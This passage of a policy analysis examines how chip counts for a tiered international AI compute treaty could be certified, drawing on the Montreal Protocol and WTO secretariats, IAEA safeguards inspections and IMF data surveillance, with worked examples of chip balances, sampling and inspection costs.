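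Self-reporting also leaves governments in control of access to their territory. It has plenty of precedent. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, report their own data, and nuclear inspections start from a state's own declaration. But the same control makes omissions hard to find. Inspectors can check listed sites far more easily than they can find unlisted ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use self-reports for a first count of chips and physical inspections to confirm it. They expect the most serious attempts at cheating to come from well-resourced states, and they warn that secret data centres may be difficult to detect.

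The best argument for self-reporting is that some facts have no other source. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has bought, but they seldom know which training runs its companies plan, who rents a given cluster or how many chips have failed. Claims about these facts are also the hardest for outsiders to contradict. It would be safer to set a country's tier by its installed chips, which others can estimate, and to use unsupported declarations only for matters that do not decide the tier, such as advance notice of a training run.

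## Certification by a treaty secretariat

A secretariat could collect the chip counts that states declare, convert them into the treaty's unit and publish the official totals. No secretariat does this for AI, but two existing treaty secretariats have calculated figures that change a country's duties. The Montreal Protocol's secretariat calculated how much of certain ozone-depleting chemicals each developing country consumed per head. The World Trade Organization (WTO) secretariat calculates income per head for a group of poorer countries, which may subsidise their exports until their income passes a set threshold.

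### The Montreal Protocol's 0.3-kilogram line

The Montreal Protocol obliges countries to phase out chemicals such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and the halons common in fire extinguishers. The treaty text in UNEP's *Article 5* allowed developing countries to delay for ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per head when they joined or at any time until 1 January 1999. These countries could also draw on the protocol's Multilateral Fund, while countries above the limit had to pay into it. A country near the limit therefore gained from a low figure, as a state near the top tier of an AI treaty would.

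The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) hosts the protocol's Secretariat. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) shows how the staff did the calculation. Each country reported how much of every chemical it produced, imported and exported. The staff gave each chemical a weight for the damage that a kilogram of it does to the ozone layer, added up the results and divided by population:

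consumption per head = sum of [weight × (production + imports − exports)] ÷ population

By May 1991 only five developing countries had sent complete data. Here are their figures for 1989, in kilograms per head:

| Country | Before weighting | After weighting | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Venezuela | 0.20 | 0.21 | yes |
| Malaysia | 0.25 | 0.29 | yes |
| Jordan | 0.26 | 1.11 | no |
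| Singapore | 0.32 | 0.55 | no |

Jordan was below the threshold by mass but far above it after weighting. Halons must account for the difference, because their weighting factors ranged from 3 to 10 and no CFC had a factor above 1. The treaty fixed these factors in an annex, so the staff did not have to choose them. A secretariat that counted chips would need a similar annex, with a new entry for every new chip.

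Another 32 developing countries had joined without sending complete data. The Secretariat temporarily classified them using the data it had, mostly unweighted totals for 1986. Ten countries that had reported nothing still got the delay. Iran had not reported either, so the staff used their own estimate of 4,400 tonnes, or 0.10 kilograms per person, and Iran got the delay too. UNEP had made similar estimates for many countries when it calculated world consumption before the treaty took effect. None of them objected, though a country has little reason to object to an estimate that gives it ten more years.

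Countries changed class as better data came in. In UNEP's *Decision V/4*, from November 1993, the parties noted that Cyprus, Kuwait, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were above 0.3 kilograms and did not qualify for the delay. The same decision moved Malta and Bahrain into the class with the delay, backdated to 1991, because their own data now put them below the limit. Bahrain had been just above it, at 0.31 kilograms for 1986, but Malta had been at 1.30, so its consumption must have fallen by about three-quarters or more. The decision doesn't mention any check of Malta's data, although cuts of that size did happen. Singapore, for example, reported 83 per cent less CFC consumption in 1989 than in 1986.

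A country had to be below the line in the Secretariat's calculations and also count as "developing". The parties drew up a list of 130 developing countries in 1989. UNEP's *Decision IV/7* records a recommendation to set no criteria for later additions and to consider each application individually. According to UNEP's *Decision IX/27*, the parties accepted South Africa's application after the country promised, among other things, not to ask the Multilateral Fund to pay for commitments that developed countries had already made. Poland, at an estimated 0.27 kilograms per head, was below the line but got no delay because it was not on the list.

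UNEP's *Definitions and classification* includes later requests from Slovenia, Cyprus, Romania, Croatia and Malta to leave the list. Some states, then, don't seek the lightest duties available, but they are exceptions, and it would be unwise to design an AI treaty around them.

### Missing data and doubtful data

The Montreal Protocol's Secretariat was much better at chasing missing figures than at questioning doubtful ones. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) covers the protocol's compliance system up to the end of 1995. In 1994, baseline data, the figures against which the treaty measures later cuts, were overdue from 51 developing countries and only nine others.

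The Secretariat sent reminders and reported the gaps to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments that handles compliance problems. The committee asked 16 persistent non-reporters to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of the countries it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. Mauritania held out until the committee recommended withdrawing its Article 5 status, then sent its data within days because it had a benefit to lose.

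Any party or the Secretariat could formally question another party's figures, but Victor found that none had done so. Secretariat staff checked whether incoming figures looked reasonable and wrote to the government if they didn't, but their annual reports covered only missing data. The committee also had a mandate to check figures but had not used it.

The Secretariat normally took population figures from the United Nations, but Lebanon submitted one that differed significantly, and the committee advised the staff to use Lebanon's. Consumption is divided by population, so a small change in the population figure can move a country across the threshold. With 900 tonnes of weighted consumption (an invented figure), a country of 2.9 million people would consume 0.31 kilograms per head, and a country of 3.1 million would consume 0.29.

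In an AI treaty, the same rule would oblige a secretariat to certify a state's declaration of 980,000 H100-equivalents even if the secretariat had good evidence that the true figure was 1,040,000, so the state would in effect be certifying its own data.

Victor describes the Secretariat as highly reluctant to open a formal case against a country, understandably, since its staff work for all the parties. Other governments could not easily open cases instead, at least in the early years, because they could see only each country's total consumption. The Secretariat kept the production and trade figures behind it in a safe.

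Victor did not think doubtful data had yet caused much trouble, given the kinds of chemicals and commitments involved. He expected worse problems under the climate convention, where implementation would be harder to measure. AI computing probably falls between the two in difficulty. Chips, like CFCs, come from a few companies and cross borders as goods. Training runs are more like emissions, because someone usually has to estimate the total. Even for CFCs, a system based on declarations can miss undeclared production. Atmospheric measurements, not government reports, exposed the illegal CFC-11 production of the 2010s.

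Reporting has since become almost complete. According to UNEP's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), every party has reported for every year up to 2023, and 197 of 198 have reported for 2024. By 28 August 2026, a month before the deadline, 136 had reported for 2025.

The same report lists eight countries that appeared to exceed a limit for 2024. Five of them then corrected their data, which brought all five within their limits. Four of these cases concerned hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals. The table gives HFC amounts in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

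| Country | First figure | Corrected figure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | 169,266 | 169,245 | 169,249 |
| Mozambique | 1,184,182 | 652,110 | 655,255 |
| Namibia | 916,622 | 600,368 | 774,924 |
| Uganda | 94,318 | 35,728 | 39,432 |

Eritrea's corrected figure was four tonnes below its limit, and Mozambique's fell by almost half, to just under its limit. The corrections may all be right. HFC limits for most developing countries only began in 2024, so honest mistakes are plausible, and countries already within their limits had less reason to recheck their numbers. In the fifth case, Sri Lanka's, the chemical had gone to an exempt use. But if states near a threshold can correct their figures, the certifier should at least be able to see the records behind each correction.

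UNEP's *Decision VI/5*, adopted under the protocol, lets a country correct its data for a given year if it explains why, but the correction cannot change its class for that year. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule to stop a state from escaping a higher tier with a late revision. The rule would need an exception for genuine errors, or a state that overcounted by accident would face the higher tier's duties for a year.

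### The WTO's $1,000 line

The WTO's subsidies agreement prohibits export subsidies, such as tax breaks that a company gets only if it exports. Annex VII(b) exempts a group of developing countries, including India, until their gross national product per head reaches $1,000 a year. In 2001 ministers specified that a country had to stay at or above this level for three consecutive years before losing the exemption, measured in constant (inflation-adjusted) 1990 dollars.

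The Secretariat publishes an update each year. WTO's *Updating GNP per capita for Members listed in Annex VII(b)* (2013) is only three pages long. The figures for the 1990s are frozen, so later revisions of national accounts do not change them. For every year since, the staff multiply the previous year's figure by the country's growth rate:

income this year = income last year × (1 + growth rate)

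India's figures were $871 for 2009, $926 for 2010 and $966 for 2011, so it stayed on the list. The staff take their income data from the World Bank, and India does not have to submit anything to the WTO for this purpose.

Ministers also made sure that nobody could block the calculation by refusing to agree on a method. If the WTO's subsidies committee did not reach consensus by 1 January 2003, its chairman's proposal would apply, and the Secretariat uses that method. The MIRI draft has no such fallback for its technical definitions, which any member of the governing council can veto.

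The choice of unit, which governments had made before the staff calculated anything, mattered far more than any error in the arithmetic. In current dollars, 19 of the 21 countries in the 2013 update had incomes above $1,000, including India, at $1,521. Under the rule that ministers had adopted, only five had left the exempt group: the Dominican Republic, Egypt, Guatemala, Morocco and the Philippines.

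The three-year rule also keeps countries from moving back and forth. Guyana was above the line in 2009 and 2010, at $1,003 and $1,013, but fell to $928 in 2011 and kept its exemption. A three-year wait suits incomes that grow by a few per cent a year, but it would be far too slow for AI computing, where China's official capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026.

### India crosses the line

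In 2017 the Secretariat's update showed India above $1,000 for 2013 to 2015. The United States began a case against India's export subsidies in March 2018. According to the WTO panel's 2019 report, both governments agreed that India had left the exempt group but disagreed about when the ban on subsidies took effect.

The agreement had given other developing countries eight years to end their export subsidies, counted "from the date of entry into force of the WTO Agreement". The United States read this literally and held that the period had ended on 1 January 2003. India argued that its eight years began when it left the exempt group and would run until 2025. Egypt and Sri Lanka supported India, arguing that it would be unfair to give India no time to adjust when countries that were richer in 1995 had been given eight years.

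The panel sided with the United States and called on India to withdraw the subsidies within 90 to 180 days, according to Reuters' *WTO panel rules India export subsidies illegal, upholds US case* (2019). But India appealed, and the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning before it could rule. Dhingra and Meyer (2021) explain in *Leveling the Playing Field* that this meant the panel's decision was not binding. They add that India had introduced a new export subsidy scheme in 2015, when it should have been preparing to wind such schemes down.

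So India and the United States could accept the same official figure and still spend years disputing its consequences. An AI treaty should specify how soon each duty begins after a state changes tier, and whether the state gets time to adjust.

India had been in a similar argument before, over textiles. Under Article 27.6 of the subsidies agreement, a developing country becomes "export competitive" in a product once it has at least 3.25 per cent of world trade in it for two consecutive years. Countries in the exempt group then have eight years to phase out export subsidies on that product, as Regulating for Globalization's *Developing Countries and Export Subsidies* (2019) explains. The country can notify the WTO that it has reached the threshold, or any other member can ask the Secretariat to compute the country's share.

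A country that wants to keep its subsidies has little reason to notify, so other countries' right to request a calculation matters. The United States used this right for Indian textiles and clothing, according to EximGuru's *US moves WTO on textile*. The two governments then disagreed about the starting date. Indian Apparel's *US Against Incentive Package For Textile Sector* reported that the United States counted from 2007, when it said India had become competitive, and wanted the subsidies ended by 2015. India counted from the 2010 calculation, which gave it until 2018.

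The three-year gap apparently came from whether one counted from when India crossed the threshold or from when someone calculated that it had. The EU's AI Act counts from when a model crosses its threshold. In a tiered treaty, duties that cannot be backdated could start when the certifier publishes its figure.

The WTO has more trouble where it depends on members to report, which it did not for India's income figure. In April 2026 the chair of the subsidies committee, Jungsoo Hur, expressed concern about low compliance with the duty to notify subsidies, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Transparency on subsidies remains central focus of SCM Committee* (2026).

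### What a secretariat could do with chip counts

A secretariat seems to be enough when it can take its data from a source the parties already accept and the treaty leaves it only arithmetic to do. The World Bank's income figures meet the first condition fairly well. They still depend on national statistics, but a government that understated its national income to keep an export subsidy would also mislead its lenders and investors.

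The arithmetic for AI computing could be just as simple once the treaty fixes the conversion factors. A small staff could do it for every party, perhaps inside an existing organisation. The United States opposes new AI oversight bodies, so using an existing organisation might also make the arrangement easier for it to accept.

The chip counts are the problem, because no institution equivalent to the World Bank publishes them. The closest substitutes are estimates from research groups such as Epoch AI, but no treaty has adopted them. Without an outside source, a secretariat would have to use states' declarations, as the ozone Secretariat did, though states would have more at stake and more to hide than they did under the ozone treaty.

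The secretariat's staff would also lack access to data centres. They could ask why a state's declared chip total had dropped by 50,000, but they could not visit to check whether the chips were still there. They would also need expertise that treaty staff rarely have, for instance to judge whether a training run really achieved only 30 per cent utilisation. The lack of expertise is probably the easiest of these gaps to fill, because the treaty could let the secretariat hire engineers.

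Giving the secretariat the power to reject a party's data is harder. A treaty could authorise it to replace a declared figure when other evidence is stronger, which would reverse the Lebanese rule. I suspect it would rarely use this power against a large state. The ozone Secretariat had the right to challenge doubtful data but did not use it in the years Victor studied, even though the countries involved were mostly small. A rule requiring staff to investigate any gap above, say, 5 per cent would help, because they would not have to take the political risk of choosing whom to question.

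For most countries, errors in the data would not matter much. A state that reported 5,000 H100-equivalents could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be far below a threshold of one million. A secretariat could certify its figure from a declaration and a quick comparison with outside estimates. The handful of states close to the threshold, or far enough above it that they could have hidden large sites, would need inspectors who can count the chips on site.

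## An independent inspectorate modelled on nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects uranium and plutonium much as an AI inspectorate would inspect chips. States declare what they hold, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. The agency calls this work safeguards. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA's summary of that year's results.

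IAEA inspectors report whether a state has kept its nuclear material in peaceful use, but they do not certify anything like a tier. The agency's Board can find a state in breach, as it did with Iran in 2025. A chip inspectorate would have to produce an official total, and the IAEA's methods of counting and cross-checking suit that job better than the kind of conclusion it usually issues.

### From a declaration to a conclusion

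The work begins inside the state. A national authority measures the nuclear material that sites receive, produce, ship and lose, and reports the totals to the IAEA, as a tutorial from NTI, an American non-profit, explains. Inspectors then check the report on site. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes what the agency's analysts do next. They have three streams of information:

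- what the state reports, either because it must or voluntarily
- what the agency collects itself, mostly through inspections
- everything else, including news reports, scientific papers, the agency's databases and information that other states volunteer.

Analysts compare the streams of information and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Krawec thinks the system works because a false declaration, to go undetected, has to match both what inspectors find and what outsiders can see.

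Much of the third stream is routine office work. Software searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new items to a database twice a day and tags each one by country and facility. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding items.

The same comparison could work for chips. Suppose a state declares 60,000 H100s at one site and inspectors count 60,000, but the site draws 120 megawatts. Based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, it should need about 78. Other computers might explain the difference, but it gives analysts a reason to ask for the building plans and send the inspectors back.

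Everything in a declaration can be correct even if it leaves out a whole site. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared locations until undeclared nuclear activities were discovered in several states. In 1993 the agency began a programme to test whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to a model for an additional agreement that states can sign to give inspectors more information and access. A tiered AI treaty would also need to test whether declarations are complete, since a state near the threshold between tiers has reason to leave chips out.

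### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors compare a site's records with its physical stock by means of a material balance:

opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock = unaccounted for

At a plant that processes plutonium, the recorded and measured amounts rarely match exactly, because some material sticks to the pipes and every instrument has a margin of error. Statisticians therefore have to judge whether the difference is too large for these causes to explain. Chips can be counted one by one, so in principle the records should match the count exactly.

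A hypothetical state whose chips are all H100s starts the year with 960,000. It imports 90,000, exports 20,000 and scraps 15,000. At the end of the year, inspectors count 985,000.

960,000 + 90,000 − 35,000 − 985,000 = 30,000

With the line at one million, the count puts the state in the middle tier, but its books imply 1,015,000, which would put it in the top tier. The treaty has to specify which figure is official.

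The missing 30,000 chips may have an innocent explanation. If 3 per cent of chips failed during the year (an assumed rate) and operators threw them out without recording it, that would account for about 29,000. Some chips may have been on a lorry between two data centres on the day of the count. Alternatively, the state may have moved 30,000 working chips to an undeclared site.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prevent most of these gaps. Parties must give 14 days' notice before they move AI chips, even within one country, and the technical body has to approve the transfer. Broken chips stay in the count until their certified destruction, so operators can't simply write them off. If a tiered treaty used the same rule, the state above would be in the top tier until it could document what happened to at least 15,000 of the missing chips. Putting the burden of proof on the state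 seems right, since it has the records and the inspectors do not. But the rule could also put honest states near the threshold in the top tier because of sloppy bookkeeping.

If a state replaced 20,000 old chips with 20,000 much faster ones, a single balance for all chip models would show no change, so each model needs its own.

### How many missing chips matter, and how soon

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect such a loss. The standard goal is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for uranium that would need further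 enrichment. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

Eight kilograms of plutonium matters equally in every country without nuclear weapons, but the number of chips that matters depends on how close a state is to the threshold for the next tier. A state with 980,000 H100-equivalents changes tier by adding 20,000, while one with 300,000 could hide another 500,000 and still be in the correct tier. A treaty could therefore define a significant quantity as the state's distance from the next threshold. It would also need a minimum of perhaps 10,000 chips, because no inspectorate could promise to detect the 1,000 chips that would move a state with 999,000 into the next tier.

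Drafters could derive a timeliness goal from what hidden chips can do:

time needed = size of the training run ÷ (hidden chips × peak speed × utilisation)

At 16-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, 30,000 hidden H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second. They would need a little under ten months to reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the large run calculated earlier, so quarterly inspections would have a fair chance of catching them. But they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a day. Scheduled visits would not help against a run that short, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips at first.

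A yearly count is enough for a tier that only determines how much a state pays towards the inspectorate, though a state near the tier's threshold may need more frequent counts. China's official computing total grew by 16 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a state with 900,000 H100-equivalents would pass one million within three months.

### The small quantities protocol as a light tier

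The IAEA has its own light tier. A state with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which exempts it from many reporting duties and inspections, as VOA explains. The exemption ends without a vote if the state exceeds limits that include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium, or if it has nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. This is the closest the nuclear system comes to automatic reclassification.

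The original small quantities protocol, from the 1970s, suspended a state's duty to submit an opening inventory and most of the IAEA's rights to inspect. This was a serious flaw, because a state could declare that it had almost no nuclear material and so keep out the inspectors who might have found otherwise. The IAEA's Board adopted a stricter text on 20 September 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (2022). States under the new text have to submit an inventory and admit inspectors, and they no longer qualify once they decide to build a nuclear facility.

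The new text applies to an existing protocol only if the state agrees to the change, and many states were slow to agree. In June 2020, almost fifteen years after the decision, 63 states had the revised version and 31 still had the old one. States new to the protocol now get the stricter terms, as Timor-Leste did in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's report to its General Conference. For 2024, the agency could draw safeguards conclusions for 175 states. The other 15 all had protocols with the old text, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the old text's limitations significantly affected the agency's ability to reach a credible conclusion.

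Saudi Arabia shows how a state can leave the light tier. In 2023 it had a small research reactor near completion in Riyadh, and loading nuclear material into it would have voided the protocol, according to Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023). Without waiting for that, the government announced in September 2023 that it would give up the exemption, and it sent a formal request in July 2024. The reactor was still not running in September 2024. The protocol ended on 31 December 2024, according to the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, fifteen months after the announcement.

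A chip treaty could copy parts of this. Every state in the lowest tier should still submit an opening count and accept occasional visits, or nobody will be able to check that it belongs there. Any later tightening should bind existing members without their individual consent. The trigger should also come early. Under the old text, a state could nearly finish a reactor while still exempt, although it had to give notice six months before fuelling it. An empty data centre with its power supply in place poses a similar problem, because operators can fill it with chips much faster than anyone can set up an inspection programme. The treaty could require a state to give notice when it approves a large site or orders the chips.

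### Krawec's mapping of IAEA tools

Krawec went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each, both for developing models and for computing hardware. She judged them on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and the time required. She discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
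| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, company disclosures and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by AI developers | Medium |
| Itemised inventory of nuclear material | Confidential inventory of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

A tiered treaty needs the chip inventory most. Krawec rates it low because it requires a central body with the power to demand the data, and no such body exists. She calls the idea "conceptually sound" and does not claim that chips are too hard to list. A treaty that created an inspectorate would remove her main objection, though negotiators would first have to overcome political resistance to such a body.

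In her version, AI developers or data centre operators would report directly to the international authority, giving the state less opportunity to adjust the figures. Governments would also have to let a foreign body collect data from their companies, and some would probably insist on handling the reports themselves, as they do with nuclear material.

### What inspectors could confirm on site

Checking how many chips a state has is much easier than checking what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues mostly address the harder problem, which involves devices that monitor chips and ways to re-run parts of a training run. For a simple cap on how much computing power someone owns, they conclude that a verifier needs only declarations of ownership and a way to rule out large hidden clusters. A tier based on the location or ownership of chips is the same kind of rule, while a tier based on use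 would also need customer records.

Inspectors could start without new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, although the highest level of auditing it describes, which includes destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check a random sample of chips against a register and install cameras where chips might be moved between visits.

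A sample can be surprisingly small. The chance that it contains at least one unlisted chip is:

1 − (1 − share of chips unlisted)^(number of chips sampled)

If 4 per cent of the chips in a data centre are missing from the register, a random sample of 74 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 1 per cent are missing, inspectors need a sample of 299 for the same chance. The size of the data centre makes almost no difference as long as it holds many more chips than the sample.

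Inspectors have to choose their samples according to what they are looking for. If they pick serial numbers from the register and look for the chips, they will discover missing chips, much as nuclear inspectors usually look for missing plutonium. To find chips that a state has left off the register, they have to pick racks on the floor and look up the chips in them. They also need access to the whole building, because a sample can't cover rooms they aren't able to enter. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another IAEA practice, checking a facility's design during construction to make sure it cannot contain hidden rooms.

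Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined state from cheating. It could presumably put the same number on two chips and show inspectors only one. They estimate that more secure identification would take one to three years and might require new or modified chips. In the meantime, power readings offer a partial check. An extra 40,000 H100s would draw about 52 megawatts, though the readings are harder to interpret when a site mixes old and new chips or AI chips with ordinary servers.

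For new chips, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples from the factory to their destruction. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, so this seems manageable. Neither paper offers an easy way to account for the millions of chips that operators installed before anyone kept a register.

### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors can count only the chips they find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. A state at 980,000 chips that wanted to hide 40,000 would therefore do better with forty small sites than with one large one, though it would need more staff, who might talk.

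Baker and colleagues treat inspections of suspected sites as only a supplement, because a state could hide a data centre underground or spread its chips over many small clusters. They put more trust in whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and the tracking of chips from the factory onward. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. An AI inspectorate would also often rely on such tips, and its independence would depend partly on whether it could test them for itself.

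An inspectorate whose figures determine a state's tier should also be able to order inspections of suspected sites on its own authority, at least in states close to a tier threshold. The MIRI draft requires every member of the governing council to consent to such an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory.

Some findings will remain ambiguous. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses: a request for clarification, a closer investigation, more intrusive methods and, in an extreme case, a demand to switch clusters off. The IAEA sometimes has a facility's whole inventory counted again, which is slow and costly. When a tier depends on a gap of 30,000 chips, a full recount would usually be worth doing.

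### The objection that chips are not fissile material

Krawec notes that critics often reject an "IAEA for AI" because the technology, the role of states and the means of enforcement are too different from those in nuclear safeguards. Unlike nuclear material, chips emit no radiation and leave no traces that a laboratory could find on a swab. From a distance they look like any other computer equipment, and Scher and Thiergart concede that lost or stolen chips would be hard to recover.

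For counting, though, many of these differences matter less. Inspectors have to measure plutonium in solutions, powders and spent fuel, but they can count chips one by one. Baker and colleagues find computing hardware better suited to accounting than the other inputs to AI development, including data, algorithms, researchers and electricity, because AI chips have few other uses and, in large numbers, take up a lot of space and power. Datasets and algorithms fit on a small drive, and electricity goes to every factory and household.

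This reply covers only part of the objection. It shows that an inspectorate could produce a good count of declared chips, which makes up most of a tier calculation. It doesn't make hidden chips easier to find or show that a chip count is a good measure of AI capability. A count is also less useful if the treaty classifies states by their largest training run, since chips look the same whatever they have computed.

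### Staff and cost

The IAEA's 2024 figures imply about 2.3 verification activities per location. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of around 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, and thousands or tens of thousands above one megawatt. Only a fraction contain AI chips, but the number of large data centres has certainly grown since then. The table applies the IAEA's rate of visits to both groups, taking 10,000 as the number of smaller sites. It assumes that a visit takes four inspectors three days, that each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, and that an inspector costs $400,000 a year, including travel and support staff.

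| Sites covered | Visits a year | Inspectors | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 above 10 megawatts | 1,150 | 140 | $55 million |
| 10,000 above 1 megawatt | 23,000 | 2,800 | $1.1 billion |

The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, so the smaller inspectorate would be well within what governments already pay for. It would also be cheap compared with the hardware. A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, which is about $500,000 for 16.

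But the cheaper option leaves gaps. A site just under 10 megawatts can hold about 7,500 H100s, so three such sites could take a state from 980,000 H100s to over a million. The computing power that fits below a fixed power limit also keeps growing, because chips' performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. It would make more sense to set the limit in H100-equivalents and to spend most of the visits on states near a reclassification threshold, with hardly any for a state that has 5,000 chips.

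Even a modest inspectorate could struggle for money as its workload grows. The IAEA says in a safeguards brochure that its funding has not kept pace with demand. An inspectorate would also take time to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections limited to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks, with a full inspection system as a long-term goal. The paper notes that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. If an AI inspectorate took even a third as long, a tiered treaty would need someone else to certify its figures for the first four years.

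## Statistical surveillance modelled on the IMF

An AI treaty could also set up a body that reviews how states produce their figures but does not recount the chips itself. This would be quicker to arrange than an inspectorate, because reviewers need documents and interviews but no right to search data centres. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) already does something similar for economic data. It reviews most members' economies once a year, a process it calls surveillance. IMF staff work mainly from the government's own figures and judge whether these are good enough to support economic advice.

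### The duty to supply data

Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's founding treaty requires every member to supply data on subjects including gold, trade, national income and prices. The IMF's Executive Board has since added others, such as government debt. *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), a guide for IMF staff, explains that members' data must be as accurate as practicable and that late data count as missing. Members can't use national laws, even those on national security, to justify withholding data, although they don't have to give details that would reveal a single company's affairs.

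An IMF member that lacks the capacity to produce a figure is not in breach, and the IMF gives it the benefit of any doubt. This rule is reasonable for a poor country with few statisticians, but it would be a bad rule for a state with 980,000 H100-equivalents, because such a state certainly has the resources to count them.

American law supports members' duty to report data to the IMF. The statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 286f* lets the president require any person to supply information that the IMF requests under Article VIII. A law implementing an AI treaty could include a similar clause for chip counts.

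The duty stays with the government. IMF staff can publish their own estimates if they label them, but an estimate does not fulfil the duty. Figures from a commercial data provider don't fulfil it either, unless the government also publishes them. The IMF therefore checks figures but does not certify them.

A government that withholds data or supplies false data faces a long series of steps. The guide covers the early ones, and a 2024 decision of the IMF's Executive Board covers the rest. This is the usual timetable when data are missing, counting 90 days as three months:

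| Step | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ask the government to explain | 4 months | 4 months |
| Senior staff get involved and may send a mission | 6 months | 10 months |
| The managing director sends a formal letter | about 2 months | 12 months |
| The government replies | at least 1 month | 13 months |
| The Executive Board considers the case | up to 3 months | 16 months |
| The government supplies the data | normally up to 3 months | 19 months |

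If the government still refuses, the Board can censure it and then bar it from borrowing. Six months after that, the IMF can suspend the country's voting rights, and after another six months it can begin to expel the country.

This is too slow for AI computing. A state with 900,000 H100-equivalents would have about 2.3 million after 19 months at the 16 per cent quarterly growth that China reported in mid-2026.

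### Standards for publishing data

The IMF also runs three voluntary standards for publishing economic data. The Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) dates from 1996 and is meant for countries that borrow on international markets. The enhanced General Data Dissemination System (e-GDDS) is the tier below it, for countries with less developed statistics. SDDS Plus, the highest tier, followed in 2012.

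Each standard specifies what a figure should cover, how often a country should publish it and how soon after the period ends. Under the SDDS, for example, a country publishes its total official reserves every month, within a week of the month's end. It publishes GDP and external debt every quarter, within three months of the quarter's end.

The e-GDDS encourages countries to publish 15 categories of data, and the IMF measures their progress against three thresholds, the last of which is close to the SDDS. A country that joins SDDS Plus must already observe the SDDS in full and meet further requirements in nine categories, according to the Financial Stability Board's summary, *Special Data Dissemination Standard Plus* (2012). The IMF allows five years to meet these further requirements in full. By early 2022, 27 countries had reached SDDS Plus (IMF 2022).

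SDDS Plus countries also have to publish metadata, which are notes on how they compiled each figure. Such a note for China's official computing totals would show whether the totals include sparsity, without anyone having to visit a data centre.

Countries have a reason to subscribe voluntarily to the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS). In a 2003 review, the IMF cited growing evidence that subscribing improved a country's access to international capital markets. Lenders don't base loans on chip counts, so a computing standard would need a different reward. For instance, exporting countries could license chip sales more quickly to states that meet the standard.

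### Judging quality

A figure can arrive on time and still be wrong. The IMF therefore developed the Data Quality Assessment Framework, which the IMF described in 2001 as a way for both the users and the compilers of statistics to judge their quality. It begins with the statistical office's legal powers and resources, then looks at five aspects of quality:

- integrity, for instance whether ministers see the figures before the public does
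- sound methods
- accuracy and reliability
- serviceability, which covers timeliness and consistency
- public access to the data and the notes behind them.

These assessments are thorough but occasional. For its regular reviews of members' economies, the IMF uses a simpler scale from A (adequate for surveillance) to D (serious shortcomings that significantly hamper it). Staff answer a questionnaire about each branch of a country's statistics, and a template takes the median of the answers. Staff can override the result if they explain why. For example, if a country has good trade and banking data but weak budget data and a heavy public debt, the median might be B, but staff could give it a C overall because the budget matters most.

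A low grade carries no penalty. For a C or a D, the staff are expected to raise data problems with the government, explain in their report how these affect the analysis, and propose improvements or technical help. For a D, they must also include the problems in their concluding appraisal.

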